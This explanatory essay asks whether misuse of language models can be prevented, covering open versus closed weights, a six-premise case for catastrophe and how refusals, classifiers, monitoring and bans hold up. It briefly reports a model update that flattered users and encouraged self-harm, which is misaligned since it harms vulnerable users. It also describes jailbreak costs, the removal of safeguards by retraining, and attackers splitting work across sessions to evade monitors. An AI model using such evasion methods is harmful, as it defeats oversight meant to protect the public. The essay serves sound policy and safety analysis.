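# Can the misuse of language models be prevented? The case for doom and the conditions under which safeguards hold

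## What does preventing misuse mean, and what is in dispute?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text of its own, including explanations, plans and working software. The knowledge that lets a model help a vaccine researcher can also help someone who wants to start an epidemic, and a model that finds flaws in software can find them for attackers as well as for the software's owner. Developers therefore train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters and monitoring. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether these protections can stop a determined person, and about what follows if they cannot.

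### Where refusals come from

A model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in its network acts on the next. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets the weights in stages. During pretraining, the developer shows the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but has no particular habit of answering questions or refusing them. Post-training, which needs less computing power, teaches it these habits. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts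 the weights to make the kind of answer they preferred more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. The safety training that follows mostly leaves the dangerous knowledge in place and changes how the model responds when someone asks for it.

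Before selling access to a model, a developer usually adds system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model's weights. These include filters that scan requests and answers, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring of how customers use the service. They work only while requests pass through machines that the developer or someone equally careful controls.

### Who holds the weights

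People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. This difference matters here because a download moves control over the model from the developer to whoever has a copy. Some companies offer something in between, letting customers retrain a copy that stays on the company's servers. Open-weight models are commonly called "open source", but the label is usually wrong because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private.

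A company can withdraw a model only while it controls every copy of the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI gave up that option for gpt-oss-120b when it later published the model's weights. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month from a single hosting site. A more drastic withdrawal followed on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it was disabling both models for every customer. Nobody could carry out such an order for a model stored on thousands of private disks. Hosting sites can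 take down the page, which stops casual users, but a motivated person will find another copy.

The developer of a closed model can also see what customers ask, ban those who ask for help with a weapon, and fix a weakness for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people ask their own copies, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Anyone with a copy can switch off the filters and, with a little further training, remove the refusals too. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept most of this, even though one of the two organisations behind the document, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself. They note that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. They add that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of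 computing power and skill, so they expect the danger from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

Developers still have reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can examine the model, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people who can't afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading system can build on one. Weights that are kept private can also be stolen, which gives the thief the same access as someone who downloads published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but judged that current security might not withstand the most capable attackers.

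### Misuse and misalignment

Discussions of AI risk often conflate misuse with misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, distinguishes them by who has the bad intent. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and misalignment when the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. They need different remedies because the developer has to defend against a person in one case and against its own product in the other.

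*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explains why solving misalignment would not also prevent misuse. An aligned system always shares the goals of some group A, which may be the developer, the paying customer or a government. Any member of A can then turn the system against people outside A, because the system gives outsiders' interests no weight. If an operator wants to release a virus, a model perfectly aligned with that operator shares that goal.

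The exception is when A includes everyone whose interests count morally, because then nobody is left outside to be harmed in this way. Commercial developers aim for a rough version of this when they train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, since a harmless model must refuse some user requests. But helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to attackers, who could not rely on a model that misunderstands instructions or makes up facts to carry out a plan of many steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse while lowering the risk of misalignment.

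The exception is also fragile, because a broad target lasts only until someone else retrains the model. A person with the weights can use the designer's own methods to train the model toward a new target, so they don't need to trick it. This is the main reason the argument about misuse so often turns into an argument about open weights.

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo argues that as models become agents that carry out long tasks alone, misusing one will basically consist of telling it to go and do something, and the harmful conduct may then look much the same whether the user or the model wanted it. This is a fair point about detection, since one monitor might catch both. They remain separate problems, however, because removing a model's own harmful aims does nothing about customers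 who want to use it for harm.

### Absent knowledge and reliable refusal

The short position paper *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks* distinguishes two ways a model can fail to help an attacker. Either the model lacks the harmful knowledge, or it has the knowledge and always refuses to share it.

Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), and each needs different evidence. An "inability" case rests on tests of what the model can do. If it fails at the dangerous tasks even with its safeguards off, the developer needs no safeguards against them. In a "red teamed" case, the developer accepts that the model could do the damage and relies on evidence that hired attackers failed to make it do so. This evidence is weaker because a real attacker may try harder or longer than the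 testers did. DeepMind's plan therefore gives its testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences.

Refusal and absent knowledge also fail differently. Refusal fails when someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, or when someone with the weights trains the refusal away. Neither method can recover knowledge the model never learned, which is why filtering dangerous material out of the training data appeals to people who want to publish weights. Filtering fails when an attacker supplies the missing knowledge, through further training or by giving the model text to read. One sceptical reader of the position paper asked how filtering could keep knowledge from a model that can search the internet.

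Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model also has a drawback, because such knowledge usually has beneficial uses too. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of strong coding skills, which are among the most valuable things a model can offer but can also be used to break into computers.

### Catastrophe and uplift

Most misuse is not catastrophic. Fraud, fake pornography and harassment do great harm to their victims, and language and image models already contribute to all of them. Catastrophic misuse means deliberate use of a model to cause mass death or comparable damage, and people worry most about biological weapons and cyberattacks. However, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses doubt that cyberattacks would be truly catastrophic by themselves and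 suggests that in most cases they would just prompt investment in defence.

A model is responsible for a catastrophe only to the extent that it raised the attacker's chance of success beyond what other sources already gave. This increase is called uplift. Researchers measure it by giving two groups the same task, one with the model and one with, for example, only the internet. Uplift depends on the baseline, meaning what the attacker already has, so a model that recites a textbook may alarm a reader but give no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

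Uplift figures are easy to misread. Suppose a model raises a small group's chance of building a weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. One can call that a fourfold increase or an increase of 0.3 percentage points. In an online discussion of whether early open-weight models made a bioweapon 1.25 times or 4 times easier to build, one participant objected that neither figure means anything without specifying which people could achieve what, and in how much time. Another pointed out that a model might also increase the number of people who try, which a test of success rates would not measure.

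### What "tractable" could mean

People who ask whether preventing misuse is tractable, that is, whether effort can realistically achieve it, may have any of three goals in mind.

The most demanding goal is to prevent every misuse, which nobody with a model on the market claims to do. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, so the goal has already failed for downloadable models. It is out of reach for closed models as well. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that works across a range of harmful requests, but the company expected someone to find one eventually.

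The dispute over that order shows why the choice of goal matters. The government's letter gave no details. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and the demonstration turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. That is a failure if the goal is to prevent every misuse, but it matters very little if the goal is to prevent catastrophe. Anthropic argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. Customers got access back on July 1, after the company agreed to block more cybersecurity requests.

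Preventing catastrophic misuse is a narrower aim, and it can tolerate leaks. Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, shows how with a small calculation. Suppose that a would-be bioterrorist needs 100 answers from a closed model, and that the developer's monitoring catches each dangerous request with a probability of just 5%. The chance of getting all 100 past the monitor is

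$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006,$$

so the developer catches the attacker 99.4% of the time, and one catch is enough to ban the user and call the police. The sum treats every request as a fresh roll of the dice. An attacker with a trick that reliably blinds the monitor would face far better odds. With 200 attackers, moreover, about one would slip through on average, and Greenblatt's answer is to tighten or close the service once several investigations are open. All of it depends on a developer standing between the user and the model. Greenblatt says plainly that the approach does nothing for open models, and would keep the dangerous ones unreleased at least until other defences are strong enough.

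A narrow aim also makes blunter tools acceptable. A filter that blocks all violent text would hinder novelists and critics, and for most purposes that drawback outweighs the benefit. But GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* argues that even fairly blunt limits on a model can be justified where the possible harm is severe.

The most modest goal is to delay misuse or make it harder. Casper and colleagues hold that a person can undo the safeguards of any model with enough retraining on enough data, so the best a developer can hope for is to make the job "sufficiently onerous". Anthropic has a similar stated aim for its closed model, that jailbreaks should either be narrow or take a lot of resources to find. This keeps out attackers who lack the resources and delays the rest, but the delay helps only if others use it to patch software or screen orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work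 whichever model the attacker has. The Effective Altruism Forum essay treats them as the main hope for the near future, but grants that they would fail if the path to catastrophe ever became cheap, local, fast and hard to detect.

Each side of the dispute argues from the goal that suits it. Pessimists tend to argue that preventing every misuse is impossible because people can remove safeguards, so strengthening them is futile. But some misuse can get through without causing a catastrophe. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), agrees that nobody can permanently align a downloadable model against misuse, but he still expects governments to clamp down after the first small disasters and before a large one. When defenders of safeguards report progress, they usually mean that misuse takes more money and time, and they hope that enough of both will prevent catastrophe.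 They still have to show that it will, since a safeguard that an attacker can remove for a few hundred dollars is no obstacle to anyone who could afford a laboratory.

Pessimists argue that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, that the weights of increasingly capable models will become public, and that someone will therefore eventually use a model to kill a vast number of people. Optimists argue that no single protection has to be unbreakable, as long as the protections together stop people who would attempt a catastrophe from causing one. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* presents this position in terms of stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and clear thresholds for release.

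## How does the case for doom go, step by step?

The pessimistic argument is older than language models. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could try to keep the method secret, but other physicists would work it out, staff would leak it and spies would carry it abroad. Once enough people knew it, some would use it, out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen. Bostrom argued that humanity was lucky that real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce.

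Pessimists about language models think that a capable enough model without safeguards would be a discovery of this sort. Their argument has six premises:

1. Models become able to give an attacker enough help to cause a catastrophe.
2. Anyone can get the weights of such a model, because a developer publishes them, a thief leaks them or another company builds an imitation.
3. Attackers can remove the safeguards at trivial cost.
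4. Nobody can recall the copies.
5. Some people want to cause mass harm.
6. The remaining defences do not stop all of these people.

So, sooner or later, somebody causes a catastrophe.

### What has to be true

For a model's help to be catastrophic, it must do more than supply knowledge of biology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about a model that could guide a person of average ability through the whole process over weeks or months, solving problems as they came up, much as tech support does. The help must also get an attacker past the other obstacles to an attack. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that a lack of technical knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle, since terrorist groups also need resources and the ability to organise the work. If those obstacles remain, even excellent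 instruction from a model could add little to the danger.

The weights become public if even one developer publishes them once. The gap between open and closed models has sometimes been very small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025 and found it 1.2 percentage points behind one of the company's frontier closed models on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. Still, a frontier model is harder to reproduce than Bostrom's secret, which a clever student could rediscover by thinking. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander recalls that in 2016 people expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had one could be their own frontier laboratory. Today, he argues, people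 who have the weights can use the model but not improve on it. The premise therefore depends on well-funded developers continuing to publish their strongest models, or failing to guard them.

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* notes that only safeguards inside the weights count on a downloadable model, and Casper and colleagues warn that removing even the more resistant ones may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Many users lack the skill or the incentive to do this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but only one person needs the skill because, as Tse and colleagues observe, whoever makes a stripped version can pass it on to a great many others. Many developers of open models also put in few safeguards to begin with, according to the February 2026 forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*.

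Hardly anyone disputes that copies of a model cannot be recalled. But a copy on a disk does not improve, while vaccines, policing and software patches can. Bostrom allows for this by describing vulnerabilities that begin with a discovery and end when protection becomes affordable. A copy remains dangerous forever only if defences never catch up with what that version can do.

The premise about motive is not obvious, because the people who want to cause mass harm must also be able to cause it. Amodei suggests that motive and ability may even be negatively correlated, because someone who can release a plague is probably a disciplined specialist with a promising career and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions. The biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but neither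 used a contagious agent. Amodei fears that a model would give a disturbed loner the specialist's ability.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that such people may not want to use it. Most of them lack the patience for a project lasting months, and a germ is hard to aim at chosen victims and may infect the person who releases it. Kempkey and colleagues add that terrorist groups with close ties to a local population risk losing recruits and resources if they kill indiscriminately. Amodei would bet against an attack coming as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he is unwilling to rely on attackers' lack of interest, because the motive "only has to materialize once".

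Whether the remaining defences would fail depends on the kind of attack. Amodei argues that a biological agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across whole populations, so much of the damage comes before any response. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where defenders might keep up if they invest enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, offers a more general reason for hope. By the time terrorists can download a dangerous model, governments and companies may have far stronger closed ones. In an exchange quoted in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, Kokotajlo says, without claiming confidence, that these systems would probably detect a group building a bioweapon and could work out how to limit the damage if they missed one. The post replies that this seems to require worldwide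 surveillance, which no country could realistically set up alone. It adds that early forms of the bioweapon risk have arrived well before the "army of superintelligences" that is supposed to deal with it.

### Many chances

The words "sooner or later" rest on a short calculation. Suppose that each attacker has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe in a given year. One attacker fails with probability $1-p$, and if the attempts are independent, all $n$ attackers fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

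$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, 10 attackers give about a 1% chance of catastrophe in a year, and 1,000 attackers give about 63%, even though no individual attacker is more dangerous. More time has the same effect as more attackers, so 10 attackers who keep trying for a hundred years also give about a 63% chance.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same mathematics to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people have the means to end it. If $E$ is the number of people or groups with the means, and $P$ is each one's yearly probability of using it, the chance of survival falls to one half after roughly $0.7/(E \times P)$ years. To see how large $E$ might become, Sotos searched a database of medical research and found about 180,000 people who had each published, within eight years, at least five papers involving genetic techniques.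 If only 10,000 people had the means, and each had a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year, the risk of civilisation ending would reach 1% in about ten years.

$E$ includes only people who can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, and better defences reduce $E$. If a model explains how to make the weapon but delivery remains as hard as before, $E$ might hardly change.

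The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on $p$, which nobody knows. If $p$ is 0.001% rather than 0.1%, the yearly risk from 1,000 attackers is 1% instead of 63%. Bostrom argues that for any terrible act, some small fraction of people would choose to commit it. This is plausible but doesn't establish how small the fraction is.

The formula also assumes that a single success is enough. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people have to work for a year. If they make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they make a germ that can kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. The formula therefore suits pandemics much better than cyberattacks, most of which do limited damage. A case for doom from cyberattacks requires either one extraordinarily large attack or a great many successful ones, and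 defenders can learn from each success.

### When attempts are not independent

Real attackers use the same models, run into the same obstacles and face the same police. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some practical step that no model can teach defeats everybody, and a 10% chance that no such step exists, in which case each attacker has a 1% chance of success each year. The average $p$ is still 0.1%, but the results are very different when many people try.

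| Attackers | Yearly risk if attempts are independent | Yearly risk if one obstacle may stop everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

The risk in the last column never goes above 10%, no matter how many people try or for how long, unless something removes the obstacle. Better models might remove it. Past failures are some evidence that an obstacle exists, and Alexander notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. But almost none of those attackers had a capable model to help them.

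Sotos writes that letting $P$ vary around its average makes survival less likely. This is true if the attackers differ from one another. For example, if 999 out of 1,000 have no chance of succeeding and one is certain to succeed, the average $P$ is again 0.1%, but catastrophe is certain. The claim is false if the uncertainty is about something all the attackers share, as in the table.

Early attempts can also affect later ones, and Alexander's case against doom depends on this. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. An anthrax mailing might then kill two people instead of one, and governments would panic and ban everything. Suppose that 100 people a year try, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The risk of at least one success over ten years is 63%, but it falls to 17% if the reaction to the first year's attacks cuts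 the number of attackers to 10 a year.

Alexander also gives the strongest counterargument: bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the time the danger is small and the time it is enormous. He thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become deadlier, and that hacking alone will get governments' attention. However, a ban cannot erase copies that people already have, so it would have to come before the truly dangerous model is released. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* gives a more general version of this condition, which is that enforcement has to work fast enough after detection.

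The risk can also grow because attackers share tools or imitate one another. A single copy of a model with its safeguards removed equips many people at once, and Bostrom expects a first attack to draw more attention to the idea among people who might imitate it. If that attack fails, or kills only a few people, the publicity could lead to more attempts as well as more policing.

### From "removable" to "futile"

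The position paper *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, written in a single day, argues that removable safeguards are not necessarily futile, since newer training methods can make tampering harder. It recommends measuring how much harder.

One commenter doubts the implication that agents will go on obeying a distant developer's orders to harm nobody and learn nothing about bioweapons. The commenter expects that owners will be free to change their agents' weights and the software around them, and that the agents will earn and spend money, hire other agents, and build new ones from pieces of other open-weight models. The commenter says that in a science-fiction novel, the next chapter would be about the system failing catastrophically.

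The paper is right that knowing someone can remove a safeguard doesn't tell us how many people will succeed, how long they will take or how much they will have to spend. But it is open to the commenter's reply, because it begins by describing an AI that "always refuses" and then gives evidence only that removing refusals can be made harder.

The commenter's objection is strong against any plan that needs safeguards to hold in every copy forever. The agents built from pieces of other models are especially hard for such a plan to handle, since a safeguard in one model does little good if attackers can download an equally capable model without one. The objection is much weaker against the claim that cost and delay would stop some attackers. That disagreement is hard to settle because neither side estimates how much cost or delay would be enough.

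Another commenter was more sympathetic but warned that "promising" methods might not be ready in time for highly capable AI. If robust safeguards proved practically impossible by then, the commenter wrote, pausing AI development might be the best option. The reply on the paper's behalf agreed that nobody yet knows whether such safeguards are possible.

### Three conclusions

The most modest conclusion is that safety training does not protect open weights. It depends only on the premise that attackers can easily remove safeguards, so it would hold even if no model could help with a weapon and nobody wanted one. It fails only if developers find a kind of training that is hard to undo, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can make models resistant enough to tampering to create a meaningful barrier.

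The claim that work on safeguards is futile is much larger. It requires that removing safeguards stay cheap whatever researchers invent. It also requires that equally capable open-weight models be available at the same time as closed ones, because otherwise the safeguards on closed models protect people in the meantime. Alexander puts the closed models about six months ahead. Finally, the claim requires that neither a six-month delay nor some extra expense for the attacker makes anyone safer. If most potential attackers are as impatient as Amodei suspects, even a modest obstacle could put many of them off, though only until somebody gives them a copy with the safeguards removed. The speaker in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a researcher who works on making safeguards more robust, maintains that some methods can meaningfully reduce the risks of open-weight models. If so, the work is not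 futile, even if every one of those methods eventually fails.

Catastrophe by default requires all six premises to hold at the same time, because the dangerous ability must become downloadable before defences against it are ready. A person who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 53% sure of all six. This calculation is as crude as the one about attackers, because the premises share causes. For example, faster AI progress would make a model's help more dangerous but might also strengthen the defenders. Kempkey and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own estimates of terrorism and war, where they risk counting the spread of AI capability more than once because it drives several pathways.

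Even if safeguards are futile, doom does not follow, because governments might still react in time, as Alexander expects. Someone could also consistently believe that safeguards are well worth building and that a catastrophe is likely anyway.

The word "default" also makes the claim conditional. Bostrom argues that if a technology of the dangerous kind exists, devastation is extremely likely unless the world moves far enough from its present limited policing, limited global governance and widely varying motives. He regards it as an open question whether such a technology exists, and says that even if it does, civilisation isn't necessarily doomed.

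The danger could be very serious even if catastrophe is not the default outcome. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models that significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models could give that help. A 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people, with a 99% chance that nobody dies, would produce the same average. According to the post, open weights also help safety research, which could matter more than those deaths if it makes an AI takeover less likely.

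## How well do safeguards hold on models that stay on the developer's servers?

Most of the case that safeguards are futile concerns models whose weights anyone can download. Skilled attackers regularly get past the safeguards on closed models too. But the time this takes ranges from a few minutes to more hours than testers have been able to spend, and the developer can still respond after an attack succeeds.

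### Five layers of protection

Developers stack several protections, expecting that an attacker who gets past one will run into another.

The model's own refusals stop people who simply ask, and a growing share of those who try tricks. OpenAI reported that its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still worked on Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, the company designed the test prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement.

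Classifiers are separate programs that read the request, the answer or both, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. They can catch harmful exchanges when a prompt has gotten past the model's refusals, since the same prompt may not work on a program that only judges text. OpenAI trains Astra's classifiers separately from its refusals so that the two are less likely to share a weakness. Some of these classifiers monitor the numbers passing through the network while the model writes an answer. If the pattern suggests that the answer will be harmful, the system pauses it while another check determines whether to block it.

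Monitoring across conversations catches projects whose individual requests look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used the company's Claude models to write guidance software for rockets. The group spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and its investigators had to link the rest to one another.

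Account bans limit the number of attempts because a banned attacker needs a new account to try again. A filter that only blocks requests lets the attacker rephrase and retry from the same account. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, excluding those with too little detail to study. OpenAI can also impose a milder penalty by switching a suspicious account to a version of the model that refuses more requests.

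A ban can't undo the help a user has already received. The Yemeni group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude. A ban may also block the wrong person. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

Verified access deals with requests that a vaccine researcher and a poisoner might word the same way. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting risky content into categories and answering only users whose verified credentials match the category, though it leaves open how the verification would work. OpenAI already runs such programmes for life-science organisations and security professionals. Members get answers that the ordinary service withholds, but OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous categories.

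### What a good classifier costs

Anthropic has published the most detail about its classifiers. The "constitution" in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model uses these rules to write many example requests and answers, some harmless and some harmful, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

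The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people, but it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. A later version reduced both problems. Anthropic reports that it added 23.7% to the computing power needed and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. In a public contest with prizes, attackers found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes the newest published version. Its classifier reads each answer together with the request that led to it, while the older one judged answers alone. A screen that needs little computing checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. This takes a fortieth of the computing that the new classifier would need to read everything, and the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic.

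In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got the protected model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. That is a strong result, but the standard is generous to the defender, because an attacker who got good answers to six of the eight would have failed the test and still learned a lot.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, has a team that attacks these systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions nearly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

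The institute also measured how long it took to get two leading models, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a method that was already public. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

Forty times ten minutes is still only about seven hours, which a hostile government or a competent criminal gang could easily spend. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, and novices matter most to the pessimistic argument about bioweapons, since experts have less need of a model. But a novice can also copy a jailbreak that somebody else found. How much protection the seven hours provide therefore depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working before the developer fixes the weakness and the attacker has to find another.

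The effort needed to break a system's safeguards is a more useful measure than whether anyone can break them. Every system can be broken, so a developer can't use the second measure to tell whether last year's work on safeguards achieved anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to make finding a universal jailbreak slow and laborious rather than impossible.

The effort needed to break a single model's safeguards varies by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the UK AI Security Institute's attack team said that one model took about five hours to break on biology and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Developers have concentrated on biology, where the worst outcomes are possible. More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with how often attacks on them succeeded, differences in ability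 accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. The success of attacks depended instead on the resources the developer had put into defence.

In 2026, experts could still bypass safeguards within hours, at least for hacking. In February, the UK AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the institute's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including long tasks the model carried out as an agent. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as summarised by the security company Penligent, reported that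 the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI fixed the known ones, but the institute expected to find more like them.

Astra, released in September, seems harder to jailbreak. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity threshold, even though, unlike ordinary customers, they could see which safeguard had stopped each attempt. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company then patched them.

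FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how much money it takes to get past a model's safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreaking tricks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one that worked in every field cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its method would have to spend more than $14,000.

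FAR.AI's price is for an unskilled attacker who recombines known tricks, so we can infer little from it about an expert who invents new ones. GPT-5.6 is the same generation of model that the British team broke within hours, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks out of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models whose safeguards are cheapest to break may matter most. FAR.AI notes that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others, so public safety depends on the weakest model that is capable enough for the job. If Grok 4.5 can do what the attacker needs, the $14,000 cost of breaking Claude's safeguards won't stop the attack. FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found has a known defence that some competitor already uses. The differences between closed models therefore come from how much their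 developers choose to spend on safeguards, which a regulator or a large customer could influence.

### Catching the attacker

Ryan Greenblatt calculates that a 5% chance of catching each dangerous request becomes a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker. This calculation is part of a larger plan in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which Greenblatt wrote with contributions from Buck Shlegeris. The plan assumes safeguards no stronger than those of GPT-4 and Claude 2, both from 2023.

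The developer first removes the riskiest biology from the main model's training data. Researchers who need that knowledge use a separate version, which requires identification such as a passport and costs perhaps five times the normal price. Several different monitoring models check the exchanges, and some receive only part of the text, which makes it hard to design one trick that gets past them all. Human experts then read the most suspicious 0.1% of exchanges. The 5% in the calculation is the chance that a given dangerous request is among them. The developer permanently bans anyone the experts catch trying to jailbreak the model. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, they also inform the FBI.

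Before launch, a team of biologists and jailbreak experts would try to get about 50 varied bioterrorism requests past the safeguards. The plan passes only if the system would very probably have caught them.

All this depends on attackers needing many answers. Greenblatt assumes they need hundreds or even thousands, because amateurs would need many hours of advice, but admits to not being a biosecurity expert and calls the number a possible crux. If ten good answers were enough, the same 5% monitor would miss the attacker 60% of the time. OpenAI similarly worries less about a single answer slipping through because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help, and it described severe harm from GPT-5.6 as requiring a chain of successful steps. Better models could shorten the chain by putting more useful work into each answer. But an agent that carries out a whole project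 from one instruction still takes many steps that a monitor can inspect.

Greenblatt's version for cybercrime is less convincing now. He reasons that thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't far better than they are does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. On that basis, keeping the damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminal requests below 100,000. But OpenAI now says that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A few requests for that kind of work could do more damage than thousands of routine ones.

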